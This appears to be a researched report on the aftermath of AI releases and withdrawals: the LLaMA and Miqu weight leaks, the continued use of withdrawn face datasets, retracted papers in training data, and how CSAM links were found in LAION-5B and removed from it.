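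Courts have paid more attention to whether weights contain copies of other people's works. The Copyright Office addressed this question in May 2025 in the third part of its report, which it has issued only in a pre-publication version. According to excerpts in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *US Copyright issues pre-publication version of 3rd report on AI training* (2025), the Office thinks the answer depends on whether a model has memorised substantial protected expression. If it has, people who copy the weights may infringe copyright even if they had no part in the training.

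Judges disagree about this:

- In a case that authors brought over LLaMA itself, a Californian judge called the idea that the model was an infringing derivative of their books "nonsensical", as Cline Williams' *U.S. Copyright Office Releases Part Three in Series on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recounts. In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, another judge let a claim proceed against a company that had merely downloaded and used a finished image model.
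- A Munich court ruled against OpenAI because its models could reproduce song lyrics, while the High Court in London held that an image model was not an infringing copy. The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* sets out the conflict. The London case was on appeal in February 2026, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *World Map Copyright Cases* (2026).

If other courts adopt the Munich view, a songwriter whose lyrics a model has memorised could have a better claim to get the model's weights taken down than the company that trained it.

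European law may also protect weights through a separate database right, which lasts 15 years. Wolters Kluwer argues that a file of weights might qualify. The European Court of Justice counts only money spent on collecting existing material, not on creating new material, so a developer would have to argue that training organises information already present in the data. The right belongs only to people and companies based in the EU, so it could not have helped Meta.

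Without copyright, Meta had a contract claim against whoever had accepted its licence and leaked the files, but little against people who downloaded the torrent, because they had never accepted the licence. A legal notice can still get files removed, since hosts rarely test the claim behind it. A project that publishes modified models removed its Llama versions in 2026 after a legal notice from Meta, according to Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*.

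### What the takedowns could not reach

Meta could ask a website to remove a link to the torrent, but the participants held the files themselves, so there was no host it could ask to delete them. The DMCA does not require internet providers to remove material that merely passes through their networks, and a takedown notice could not remove copies people had already downloaded.

Programmers also made the leaked files much easier to use. On 10 March, a week after the torrent appeared, Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a free program that runs LLaMA on an ordinary computer. It can store each parameter in about 4 bits instead of Meta's 16, which shrinks the 13-billion-parameter model from about 26 gigabytes to 6.5. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, ran that version on a MacBook. Meta could not use a takedown notice for its weights against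 llama.cpp, because the program does not contain them.

Stanford researchers announced Alpaca on 13 March. They had trained the smallest LLaMA model to follow instructions, using 52,000 examples they generated with an OpenAI model. The project cost less than $600. They held back Alpaca's weights while they talked to Meta, but they published the examples and the training code, so anyone with the torrent could repeat the work.

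A group led by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, released Vicuna on 30 March. They had spent around $300 training the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. To respect Meta's licence, they published only the differences between their weights and Meta's, which users added to LLaMA's weights to reconstruct Vicuna. The differences are useless without LLaMA, but they work equally well with an official or a leaked copy, so withholding Meta's weights barely affected who could use Vicuna.

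### The senators' letter and the evidence of harm

On 6 June 2023, US Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. They argued that Meta should have known LLaMA would spread widely and appeared not to have meaningfully assessed that risk (Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, 2023). They accepted that open models help research and competition, but thought a company could respond to abuse more effectively when it ran the model centrally, at least at that stage of the technology.

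The senators asked nine sets of questions in the letter and set a deadline of 15 June. Several were about incident response. The senators wanted to know how many researchers Meta had approved and how it had vetted them, what it had done to track the model's distribution and misuse, and whether it had considered letting researchers use LLaMA on Meta's own servers instead. They also asked for copies of any DMCA notices.

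The senators gave little evidence of actual harm. They noted that people had used LLaMA to write dating profiles and automate conversations on Tinder, and that Stanford had closed its Alpaca demo after it gave false and troubling answers. They also reported that LLaMA would write a message posing as someone's son in need of money, which ChatGPT refused to do. This shows that LLaMA lacked a safeguard, but it's less clear that this added much danger, since a competent fraudster can write such a message without help.

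Another example, the chatbot BasedGPT, is hard to attribute to the leak. Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer, built it using LLaMA, and people prompted it to produce hate speech, but Ortega said it ran on a legitimate download. When news of the leak broke, the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish predicted "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, quoted in The Verge, replied that people had long predicted a wave of malicious use of language models and that there seemed to be no documented cases. But fraudsters don't usually say which model they used, so a moderate amount of harm could easily have gone unnoticed.

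The benefits are easier to see. Within a month, people without a laboratory's budget could run a capable language model at home, examine it and retrain it, and llama.cpp later became a standard tool for running models locally. Not all of this depended on the leak, since Stanford could have built Alpaca from an approved copy and many of the experimenters might have got access eventually. Stella Biderman, who directed the non-profit research group EleutherAI, thought the leak would also harm research by damaging trust between companies and academics and making people less willing to share models.

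The leak seems to have done more good than harm, mainly because LLaMA was not very dangerous. This does not show that leaks are generally harmless. If the model had been useful for serious cyberattacks, Meta would have had only the same weak tools for responding.

### How Meta changed course

Meta released LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, on 18 July 2023, six weeks after the senators' letter. This time almost anyone could download the weights, and businesses could use them commercially. Users had to accept a licence and an acceptable use policy. The licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for separate permission, and the policy banned various harmful uses. Meta also published chat versions trained to refuse dangerous requests. People had little reason to look for the torrent now that they could get a better model legally.

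It's unclear how much the leak influenced this decision. Meta's senior researchers already favoured openness, and the popularity of Alpaca and Vicuna had shown how much outsiders would build on its models. After the change, Meta relied on conditions of use rather than on keeping the files private. Those conditions are hard to enforce. Henderson and Lemley found in 2024 that no model developer had gone to court over such terms, even though people regularly broke them.

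A later Llama licence allows Meta to end the agreement if a user breaks it, and the user must then delete all copies, as ConductAtlas' *Llama Community License Agreement* explains. This right to recall the model might work against a company with a legal department, but Meta would first have to discover the breach, and an anonymous user could ignore the demand. In 2026 Meta gave up this right for one new model, Muse Glimmer, by releasing it under Apache 2.0, which Willison (2026) welcomed as an improvement on the Llama licences.

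### Mistral and the Miqu leak

Mistral reacted very differently to a leak. On or about 28 January 2024, a user called Miqu Dev posted a 70-billion-parameter model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. Early testers found that it came close to GPT-4 on one benchmark. Some guessed that "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized", a compressed version of a Mistral model.

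Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed within days that the model was Mistral's. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* quotes his explanation that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. Mensch described it as an old model that Mistral had retrained from Llama 2 and shared "quite openly". The leaked copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a company trace a copy to its recipient.

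Mensch opened a discussion on the leaked model's page by proposing an edit titled *Might consider attribution*. Mistral did not ask Hugging Face to remove the files. The thread is listed on Hugging Face's *Arthur Mensch* page as started by that account, and it drew 106 comments. Most users who replied were amused, and several praised the company. One angrily told the others that they were celebrating a stolen model and that Mistral could have had it taken down.

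Mistral's response was probably better than a takedown, which would have left the 4chan copies in place and given people a reason to make more, as the deletion of WizardLM-2 did a few months later. Mensch even used his confirmation of the leak as publicity, adding that the company had made good progress since and telling readers to stay tuned. But Mistral could be relaxed because the leaked model was already out of date and nobody had found anything especially dangerous in it. Its legal claim was also weaker than Meta's, since it had started from Meta's weights. As an EU company, it could at least have tried to assert the database right, although no court had tested that argument.

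Mistral's most useful precaution was giving the customer only a compressed version of the model, so the original weights never leaked. Users soon converted the leaked files back to a 16-bit format, which made further training easier but could not restore the precision lost in compression.

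## Withdrawn face datasets that stayed in use

Researchers had been copying and adapting three image datasets, DukeMTMC, MS-Celeb-1M and Tiny Images, for years before the publishers withdrew them in 2019 and 2020, whereas the leaks Meta and Mistral faced were only days old. Many of the datasets' users were easier to find than people sharing a torrent, because they published papers naming the data they had used. Outsiders could also use those papers to measure how much use continued after the withdrawals, which nobody could do for LLaMA.

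### What the publishers withdrew

In March 2014, researchers at Duke University filmed about 2,000 people, mostly students, walking around campus. Eight cameras recorded 85 minutes of video each, more than 2 million frames in all. The team published the footage in 2016 as DukeMTMC, a dataset for testing programs that track several people from one camera to the next. The Duke Chronicle's *A Duke study recorded thousands of students’ faces* (2019) reports that Chinese researchers accounted for 143 of the papers known to cite it, almost half. Several surveillance companies and two military academies had tested software on it.

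After press reports, Duke's research ethics board investigated. It had approved filming in a defined indoor space and sharing the data only with researchers who asked for it, but the team had filmed outdoors and put the data on a public website. The site went offline on 25 April 2019, and Duke admitted that it had "no way of knowing" what people had done with the data. Carlo Tomasi, the professor in charge, apologised in a letter to the student newspaper, The Duke Chronicle (*Video analysis research at Duke*, 2019). In the letter, he wrote that posters had told passers-by how to get their data erased and that nobody had requested this, but he did not ask anyone to stop using the dataset.

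MS-Celeb-1M, which Microsoft published in 2016, contained more than 10 million images of nearly 100,000 people, according to The Irish Times' *Microsoft quietly deletes largest public face recognition data set*. Microsoft collected the images from the web without asking the people in them. Many of these people were not celebrities, and Fortune (2019) mentions journalists and privacy researchers. Microsoft removed the dataset without an announcement in spring 2019, soon after critical reports about it. The company never gave an ethical reason for the removal, and told the Financial Times that "the research challenge is over" and that the employee who ran the site had left.

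Tiny Images was a general collection of 79.3 million pictures, each 32 by 32 pixels. Its creators, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and New York University, gathered the pictures automatically from search engines, using nouns from WordNet, a dictionary database. Prabhu and Birhane (2020) found in *Large image datasets* that the labels included racial slurs. According to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*, nearly 2,000 images were labeled with one such slur, and others had labels such as "child molester".

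The creators withdrew Tiny Images within days of press enquiries in mid-2020. In an apology reproduced by The Next Web (2020), they explained that the collection was too large and the pictures too small for people to check by eye. They also asked researchers to stop using the dataset and delete their copies, but had no way to enforce this. Duke and Microsoft withdrew their datasets without attempting such a recall.

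### How much use continued

Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, measured how published research used face datasets after they were withdrawn. From a list of 54 face and person recognition datasets, they chose the two most cited that had been withdrawn, DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M. They added Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), an older dataset that was still available. They did not study Tiny Images.

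They used Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers, to collect papers citing the three datasets. They searched these for derivatives, then added the papers citing any derivative with at least 100 citations. By December 2020 they had 1,393 papers for DukeMTMC, 1,404 for MS-Celeb-1M and 7,732 for LFW. From each group they drew 20% or 400 papers, whichever was fewer, spread across the years of publication. This gave 946 different papers. Peng then read each one and recorded whether the researchers had used the data, and in which version. In 42 of 446 cases, Peng could not tell exactly.

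| In the sample | DukeMTMC | MS-Celeb-1M |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Papers read | 275 | 276 |
| Uses in papers published in 2020 | 73 | 54 |
| of the original dataset | 1 | 11 |
| of derivative datasets | 72 | 17 |
| of models already trained on the data | 0 | 26 |

The sample covers about a fifth of the papers, so the full collection probably contains about 365 uses of DukeMTMC and 270 of MS-Celeb-1M in 2020 alone. The true totals should be higher, because the search missed some derivatives. Across all years, a summary table in the paper lists 114 sampled papers using DukeMTMC or its derivatives and 179 using MS-Celeb-1M. These two figures seem to be swapped, because the detailed results include 142 uses of one DukeMTMC derivative alone.

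Peng and colleagues had published an early report on the project, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, which counted at least 135 papers that used DukeMTMC after its removal, at least 116 of them (86%) through derivatives. The final paper doesn't repeat these numbers. It covers a sample from 2020, while the early count starts in June 2019, which the researchers then believed was the removal date. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) also gives a June date, apparently for the same dataset, but Duke's own date is 25 April. The different periods can't explain the gap between 135 papers and an estimated 365 uses, so the early count was probably incomplete. In both versions, most of the use went through derivatives, and the final paper's 72 of 73 is the better figure for 2020.

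Some of the 2020 papers must have been under way before the withdrawals, because research takes months to publish. As with WizardLM-2, nobody knows how much the datasets would have been used if they had not been withdrawn. The papers also provide little evidence about companies and governments that use such data without publishing.

### Why the withdrawals achieved so little

Peng and colleagues found no remaining copy of the original DukeMTMC. Duke's withdrawal of the original files was therefore about as successful as a withdrawal can be, but 72 of the 73 uses in 2020 did not depend on them. One derivative, DukeMTMC-ReID, accounted for 63 uses. Its makers had cropped individual pedestrians from the footage to test person re-identification, the task of recognising the same person in images from different cameras. Tomasi had never worked on facial recognition, but the derivative suited surveillance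 research better than the original did and became far more popular. It was still available for download. A single successful takedown request to its host might have prevented more use than removing the original did, at least until someone uploaded another copy.

The original MS-Celeb-1M remained available through the Internet Archive and Academic Torrents, a file-sharing site for researchers, as did five derivatives containing its images. But nearly half of the uses in 2020 involved models already trained on the photographs, which can recognise faces without the user having the dataset. Peng and colleagues found 21 GitHub repositories that had released such models, and 20 still offered them.

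Licences gave the publishers little control. DukeMTMC had a Creative Commons licence similar to Galactica's, so people could keep sharing and adapting the data for non-commercial purposes after Duke withdrew it. Microsoft's stricter licence allowed only non-commercial research and prohibited redistribution, but it was unclear whether these terms applied to models trained on the images. The licence also disappeared from Microsoft's website along with the dataset, so anyone who found a copy of the data later would have had trouble learning that they weren't supposed to share it.

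Only three of the 21 repositories limited their models to non-commercial use. Of the other 18, nine had licences that permit commercial use and nine had no licence at all, according to Peng and colleagues' own list. Their description of all 18 as commercially licensed is therefore an overstatement. In online discussions about commercial use of models trained on non-commercial data, one person said people assume the data's licence terms don't carry over "because it would be extremely inconvenient if they did".

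The remaining cause was that neither publisher's website told visitors to stop using the data. Duke's page for DukeMTMC stopped loading, and Microsoft's site contained only filler text. Peng and colleagues found five Reddit posts from people looking for copies after the removals, including a student who was stuck on a thesis without DukeMTMC. However, two of the five mentioned the privacy investigations and asked for the data anyway. Researchers need to test a new method on the same data as earlier methods to show that it is better, so some would probably have kept using a popular benchmark whatever its publisher said.

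Tiny Images should be the best test of a clear notice, but there is no comparable count of its use before and after the withdrawal. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) reproduces a listing on the website Papers with Code with a warning that the dataset "has been retracted and should not be used". The best-known derivative of Tiny Images, the small image dataset CIFAR-10, has remained a standard benchmark. CIFAR-10's creators chose ordinary categories such as cats and trucks and relabelled the pictures, so it did not inherit the slurs. Most users probably did not think the withdrawal concerned them.

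### Who should look after a released dataset

Peng and colleagues propose that people keep managing a dataset's risks for as long as others use it, which they call stewarding. They separate responsibility from blame, so that whoever is well placed to reduce a harm should do so even if someone else caused it.

Creators would have the most to do. They would watch for misuse and update the licence, documentation or access rules as needed. The licence would state whether its limits apply to trained models and which derivatives are allowed, and creators could require permission for any others. When withdrawing a dataset, they would say so explicitly and try to get the notice displayed wherever copies or derivatives remained.

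Conference committees would require authors to name their datasets, justify using them, confirm that they followed the terms, and check for retractions. Users would read the documentation and identify the exact version they used. Other researchers would study how people use a dataset without waiting for a scandal.

Committees that review papers probably have the most power over the continued use of withdrawn datasets, because researchers need to publish and a committee can reject a paper whose data came from a derivative on someone else's server. Rejection would not affect a company that only wants a working product. Ethics boards are a weaker option, since under US rules they should not consider the long-range effects of applying research. Duke's board could act because the team had broken specific terms of its approval.

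In 2021, none of the 38 datasets in the study was in a shared repository or had a permanent identifier, and only six of 60 sampled papers linked to their data. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* found in 2024 that there was still no standard process for withdrawing a dataset, although researchers had proposed a standard form for withdrawal notices. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) uses the term "zombie datasets" for withdrawn datasets that keep circulating, and warns that using them may bring legal trouble.

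Lasting duties could further discourage dataset creators, who told Peng and colleagues that their work already earned little recognition. Creators also change jobs, as the employee behind Microsoft's site did. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) suggests that government agencies, industry groups or public-interest organisations could publish the warning when the developers are gone. This seems more realistic than expecting every author to stay involved for decades.

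Another objection is that removing a dataset makes it harder to study the systems built with it. Peng and colleagues take this concern from the scholars Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen, who want future researchers to have access to removed datasets without causing further harm. Controlled archives could address the concern for most datasets, but hardly for illegal material such as the child abuse images that researchers later found through LAION-5B, a much larger image dataset.

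### Software projects in 2022

In *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning*, Chen, Yoshida and Takada (2023) looked for software still using withdrawn datasets. On 10 December 2022, they found 13 GitHub repositories connected with MS-Celeb-1M, four of which were machine learning systems that used it. They also found two such systems that used DukeMTMC and two that used Tiny Images.

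Chen and colleagues compared the four repositories with the 21 that Peng and colleagues had found, and concluded that use of MS-Celeb-1M was declining. The comparison doesn't support this. Chen and colleagues searched for the dataset's name, whereas Peng and colleagues searched for six kinds of model they already knew people had trained on it. A name search can miss a project that offers one of those models but doesn't mention the dataset prominently.

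Chen and colleagues also examined 263 popular image-related projects. Six of the 116 that named their datasets used withdrawn ones. The other 147 didn't name any, so six is a minimum. Some public software therefore still depended on withdrawn data more than two years later, but these figures don't show whether the withdrawals had reduced the number of projects using it.

### Retracted papers in AI training data

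Scientific journals have a much more established way of marking bad material. When they retract a paper, they usually leave it online with a notice, and the public Retraction Watch database lists it. In October 2026, Gracia tested whether those notices reach the people who build training datasets (*Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, 2026).

Gracia searched peS2o, a collection of scientific texts for training language models, for 38,422 papers retracted before December 2022. Comparing titles and years produced 12,651 matches. Only 25 of the first 30 matches checked were correct, which failed the study's control. Gracia kept the same matching rule and checked 150 new matches, of which 145 were correct. At that rate, the collection contains about 12,229 retracted papers, roughly a third of those searched for. For 115 of the 145 confirmed papers (79%), nothing in the collection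 mentioned the retraction.

Gracia tried to count the papers in peS2o that cited retracted work, but could not because the collection contains almost no reference lists. Gracia then took 400 retracted papers at random and found 397 of them in OpenAlex, a public index of research. Other authors had cited 212 of these (53%) a year or more after the retraction. A check of how they used the retracted work also failed, because it confirmed only 24 of 32 citations and the study required 28. None of those 24 mentioned the retraction, but they are only examples. A single AI model did nearly all the reading for the study, and Gracia co-founded a company that develops the measuring tool.

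The count of 12,229 is still fairly reliable because the second check measured the error rate directly. It shows that warnings get lost when people copy texts into a dataset, even though the warnings are public and easy to look up by computer. It can't show that removal failed, because journals rarely try to remove retracted papers. It also doesn't show that any model learned something false, since journals retract papers for many reasons, including duplicate publication, and Gracia found no proof that models' wrong answers came from the datasets in the study.

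Another part of the study gives some support to attaching notices to copies. Gracia showed five language models 59 pairs of passages from European Union laws, each with an original error and its official correction, and asked which version applied. Without labels, the models chose the correction 53% of the time, hardly better than guessing. When each passage had its date and the correction was labeled as a correction, the four larger models chose it at least 99% of the time. But the labels were part of the question, and Gracia did not test whether they would work as well in training data.

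## LAION-5B and the child abuse material found in it

In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory, a group that researched the abuse of online services, reported that the image dataset LAION-5B contained links to child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The dataset's publisher could hardly inspect the images, as the publishers of the face datasets could, because even accidentally viewing or possessing CSAM is a federal crime in the United States, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023). The publisher therefore had to clean the dataset without viewing the suspect images, while other people held copies of the full dataset.

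### What LAION-5B contains

LAION is a German non-profit organisation that makes open datasets for AI research. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team built the collection from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They selected images with alt text, the short description that screen readers read aloud to blind users. They then used CLIP, an OpenAI model that converts images and texts into lists of numbers called embeddings. A picture and a fitting description get similar embeddings, so the team could discard pairs that didn't match. This removed about 90% of some 50 billion images and left 5.85 billion.

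Each entry in LAION-5B consists of an image's web address, caption, dimensions and a few scores, including one for how likely the image is to be pornographic. LAION did not publish the images themselves, so someone who wants to train a model on them runs a program that downloads them from the original websites.

If a website deletes a picture, the link to it stops working in every copy of LAION-5B, even one on a private computer. Responders don't have this advantage with model weights. But anyone who has already downloaded the picture still has it.

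LAION had tried to filter out illegal images before release. *LAION-400-Million Open Dataset* (Schuhmann, 2021) describes the procedure used for a smaller predecessor, and LAION later cited this procedure as the safeguard for both datasets. A program compared each image's embedding with those of category words and marked the image as explicit, uncertain or unlikely to be explicit. It then discarded any image in the first two groups if the caption or embedding suggested that the image showed children.

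The first stage was probably the weak one. The team checked 3,456 entries and found 12 explicit images, of which the program had marked only four. An explicit image that the program marked as unlikely to be explicit would apparently have skipped the checks for children. Twelve images are too few to estimate the error rate well, but a filter like this would not have caught everything in a collection of billions.

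Schuhmann and colleagues left most explicit images in LAION-5B and gave them a score so that users could decide what to exclude. They warned that automated filters were "far from perfect" and recommended the dataset only for academic research, but *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) describes substantial use of it for training commercial models. The best-known models trained on parts of LAION-5B are the early versions of Stable Diffusion, a series of image generators with public weights. Google used the predecessor, LAION-400M, to train the first research version of its image generator Imagen, but never released that version.

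### How Stanford searched without looking

People had suspected the problem for some time. In 2021, LAION's lead engineer wrote in a public chat that the team had tried to remove links to such images but there was "no guarantee all of them are out". In August 2022, a user reported a suspicious entry to Hugging Face, which hosted the dataset. A LAION engineer replied seven months later that the link was dead and the entry gone. Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist, Margaret Mitchell, later wrote that people had spent a lot of time looking for CSAM and found none.

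Alex Champandard, an AI researcher, took the matter to David Thiel, the Stanford group's chief technologist. The first sample Thiel checked also produced no matches, but he started a systematic search in September 2023 and published the results in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023).

The search relied on hashes. Child-protection organisations keep lists of hashes of known abuse images, which others can use to recognise those images without viewing them. An exact hash matches only an identical file, so changing a single pixel prevents a match. A perceptual hash describes roughly what a picture looks like and still matches after small changes. Project Arachnid's *A world leader in reducing the availability of child sexual abuse material* describes a Canadian detection service that uses both.

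Thiel described the steps in an interview with Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*:

1. Thiel selected entries that LAION's own classifier had scored as most likely to be explicit and sent their addresses to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service. PhotoDNA fetched the images and compared their perceptual hashes with its list, so Stanford never downloaded them.
2. Matches went to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), a charity whose staff may view such images. They confirmed them or rejected them as false matches.
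3. Thiel used the embeddings of confirmed images to find entries with similar content, known as nearest neighbours, and sent those to PhotoDNA as well.
4. A classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, looked for abuse images that were not yet on any list. C3P reviewed its top results.
5. Thiel compared exact hashes supplied with the dataset against a list from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US organisation that receives reports of such images.

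Thiel had to choose which entries to check, because PhotoDNA accepted only about five requests a second by default, and checking all 5.85 billion would have taken 37 years. The neighbour search narrowed the selection. MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* reports that in one portion of the dataset, 27 initial matches led to 2,773 candidates. Of these, 1,954 were still online, and PhotoDNA matched 88 of them, or 4.5%. The 88 were copies of only 43 different images, some of which appeared up to eight times. A model is more likely to reproduce an image that is repeated in its training data.

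### 3,226 suspected and 1,008 confirmed

In Stanford's search of the dataset, Thiel found 3,226 entries that probably pointed to abuse images, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. LAION describes the 1,008 as links that still worked in December 2023, so reviewers may have been unable to open many of the other 2,218, which are not known to be false alarms.

Thiel considered even the larger number a significant undercount. Hash lists are incomplete, classifiers miss some images, and about 30% of all the links Stanford checked were dead. If abuse images had disappeared at the same rate, the original number would have been about 1.4 times the number still online (1 ÷ 0.7). They probably disappeared faster, since websites have more reason to delete them. Thiel told Hendrix that the true total could be two to five times what the search found, but called this a gut feeling.

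### Eight months offline

Bloomberg told LAION about the report a day before publication. On 19 December, LAION withdrew LAION-5B, LAION-400M and the derivatives it knew of, and deleted data on its own systems that might contain the links. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* reports that LAION took LAION-5B down from its own site and Hugging Face.

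In its notice, LAION (2023) called the withdrawal temporary. After talking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, it added that EU data protection law required the immediate deletion of the CSAM data. It also urged everyone with LAION-5B to delete it or remove the suspect material. Like the creators of Tiny Images, LAION did not know who had the files it was trying to recall.

LAION complained that Stanford had told the press first, and Thiel confirmed that Stanford had not contacted LAION. In software security, researchers normally warn the publisher privately and allow some time for a repair. The complaint seems fair, because LAION withdrew the data almost at once when it heard, and could presumably have done so weeks earlier. But the user report of 2022 had gone unaddressed for seven months, and Stanford did pass the addresses to NCMEC and C3P so that the images themselves could be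 removed, which was more urgent than notifying LAION.

LAION first hoped to finish its review in the second half of January 2024, according to The Decoder, but did not publish a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, until 30 August. LAION received the hash lists it needed between February and April, according to the work log in its announcement (LAION, 2024).

LAION already had exact hashes of the images in LAION-5B. It had computed them in early 2023 to help users notice if someone had replaced the picture at a listed address with a malicious one. It could therefore compare its hashes with the child-protection lists without opening any links, even for images that were no longer online.

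| Source of the list | Hashes supplied | Matches in LAION-5B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internet Watch Foundation (UK) | 2.2 million | 18 |
| C3P (Canada) | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Stanford | 3,114 | 1,714 |

The matches add up to 2,861, but LAION reports removing 2,236 links, presumably because some links were on more than one list. Stanford's list, though short, produced more matches than the other two combined because Thiel had compiled it by searching this dataset. The other two must still account for at least 522 of the removed links.

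The 2,236 links amount to about one in 2.6 million of the original entries, or one for every 2.5 million that remain. LAION goes too far in calling this number a strict upper bound and arguing that it refutes claims of many thousands. The number may well be an upper bound on working links to images that the partner organisations knew about and that LAION could match exactly. But at least 1,400 of Stanford's own hashes matched nothing in LAION's records, perhaps because websites had since resized or recompressed the pictures. LAION's method also could not find abuse images that nobody had reported yet.

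Re-LAION-5B comes in two versions. For "research", LAION also removed about 65 million entries (1.1%) with very high scores for explicit content and suspicious words in the caption. For "research-safe", it lowered the threshold to exclude most pornography and removed 176 million (3%). LAION says the new dataset has 5,526,641,167 pairs, about 320 million fewer than LAION-5B, but doesn't explain why the difference is so much larger than either removal.

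Users must now state their affiliation and accept conditions before downloading the dataset, so LAION can contact them if another fault turns up. But the data's Apache 2.0 licence lets them pass it on to others who have given LAION no details.

### Cleaning an old copy

Re-LAION-5B contains nothing that was not in LAION-5B, so anyone who has the old dataset can compare the two lists of entries and delete everything that appears only in the old one. They don't need to download the new dataset in full, open the images they delete, or find out why LAION removed them.

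The same comparison works for a derivative, which may contain only a small part of LAION-5B. Whether a derivative is likely to need cleaning depends mostly on its size. If someone picked n entries at random, the chance that none of the 2,236 links was among them would be about (1 − 1/2,600,000)ⁿ, which is 68% for a million entries but only about 2% for ten million. Real derivatives aren't chosen at random, so a collection of landscapes is probably safer than a random sample of the same size, and a collection chosen for nudity is much more dangerous.

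Comparison removes only what LAION removed, so unknown and altered abuse images stay in the dataset. A holder who has downloaded the pictures could also submit them to a perceptual hash service. *From Pixels to Prose* (2024) describes such a check on PixelProse, a captioned image dataset drawn partly from another large web collection, CommonPool. The check found 92 matches even though the collection had already been filtered for explicit content, and the matches were removed.

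Holders also have to delete the pictures they downloaded, because deleting a line from the list doesn't delete the file. LAION's usual download tool stores each image's address next to the picture, which makes the right file easy to find. If a derivative kept the pictures but not the addresses, its holders have nothing to compare. Backups need to be checked and cleaned too, and are easy to forget. Comparing addresses has no effect on a model already trained on the images.

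Nobody knows how many holders have cleaned their copies. Some researchers have moved to the new version, and *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) presents a dataset built from it. But *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) describes LAION-Aesthetics, a selection of attractive images from LAION-5B, as still widely used for training. LAION says it filters its later derivatives to the stricter "research-safe" standard, but a user can't tell from the name whether a copy is old. When mattmdjaga asked about one subset on Hugging Face, in *Is this pre or post the stanford report for CSAM?*, a LAION member could say only that they believed someone had filtered it as much as possible.

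### Could the cleaned version reveal the links?

Thiel began the project thinking that the answer was to find the links and delete them. But hubs keep a history of changes, so if LAION had deleted a few thousand lines, the change log would have been a public list of addresses of child abuse images. Deleting the history would not have helped, because anyone with an old copy could find the deleted links by comparing it with the new one, as honest holders do to clean their copies.

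Thiel concluded that the LAION datasets "kind of just need to be scratched", with perhaps some copies kept for research. If people were going to keep using them, Thiel thought the datasets would need much more drastic changes, such as removing all explicit images or all images of children.

LAION chose a version of the second course. It removed 65 million entries along with the 2,236 links, so comparing the old and new versions turns up about 29,000 entries for each link. LAION considers this safe enough to recommend the comparison publicly. It also estimates that 1,228 of the links were already dead by December 2023. Researchers lose many harmless images, but they can easily spare 1.1% of such a large dataset.

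The disguise would matter less if the websites deleted the images. LAION found it worrying that about a thousand links to well-known abuse images still worked more than a year after it had assembled the dataset, and it called on law enforcement to act against the hosts. The matches included pages on Reddit, Twitter and WordPress. Thiel suspected that such sites had checked new uploads but not the images they already stored, and he recommended that they check those too.

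### Photographs that are on no list

Hash lists do not help find ordinary family photographs. Human Rights Watch found pictures of 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children in LAION-5B, some with captions or other details that made the children easy to identify. The photographs were legal, but people could use models trained on them to make sexual deepfakes of other children.

Human Rights Watch sent LAION 399 links. LAION removed all that matched, although it thought many contained nothing private, and Human Rights Watch confirmed that the pictures were missing from the new version. Human Rights Watch had found 720 children, which doesn't necessarily conflict with the number of links because one photograph can show several children. It said it had reviewed less than 0.0001% of the dataset, which is under 5,850 entries. Scaling up from that sample would give an enormous number, but this would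 be misleading if the researchers deliberately looked for pictures of children, as seems likely.

Finding the rest would require people to search for themselves or their children, and Schuhmann and colleagues offered a search tool for this purpose. However, *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* recounts that when someone found their own medical records through LAION-5B and wanted them removed, a LAION author referred them to the website that hosted the images. This was a poor answer for the person affected, but it had some value because deleting an image at the source disables the link in every copy of the dataset. LAION could also have removed the entry.

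### Stable Diffusion 1.5

Thiel thought most of the harm came from models rather than the dataset. The report singled out Stable Diffusion 1.5, which the New York company Runway released in 2022. It was the most popular model for generating explicit images, and people had probably made thousands of derivatives from it.

It is hard to say how much the abuse images in the training data contributed to the models' ability to generate such material. The early models had learned from pornography and from innocent pictures of children, and could combine the two. Thiel wrote that the abuse images probably had some influence too, but that their number did not prove the influence was large. A model trained on the cleaned "research" version of the dataset, which still contains pornography, might therefore have much the same ability. Removing 2,236 links matters for the victims in those pictures and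 for the legal position of people who download them, but it probably wouldn't have made Stable Diffusion 1.5 safe.

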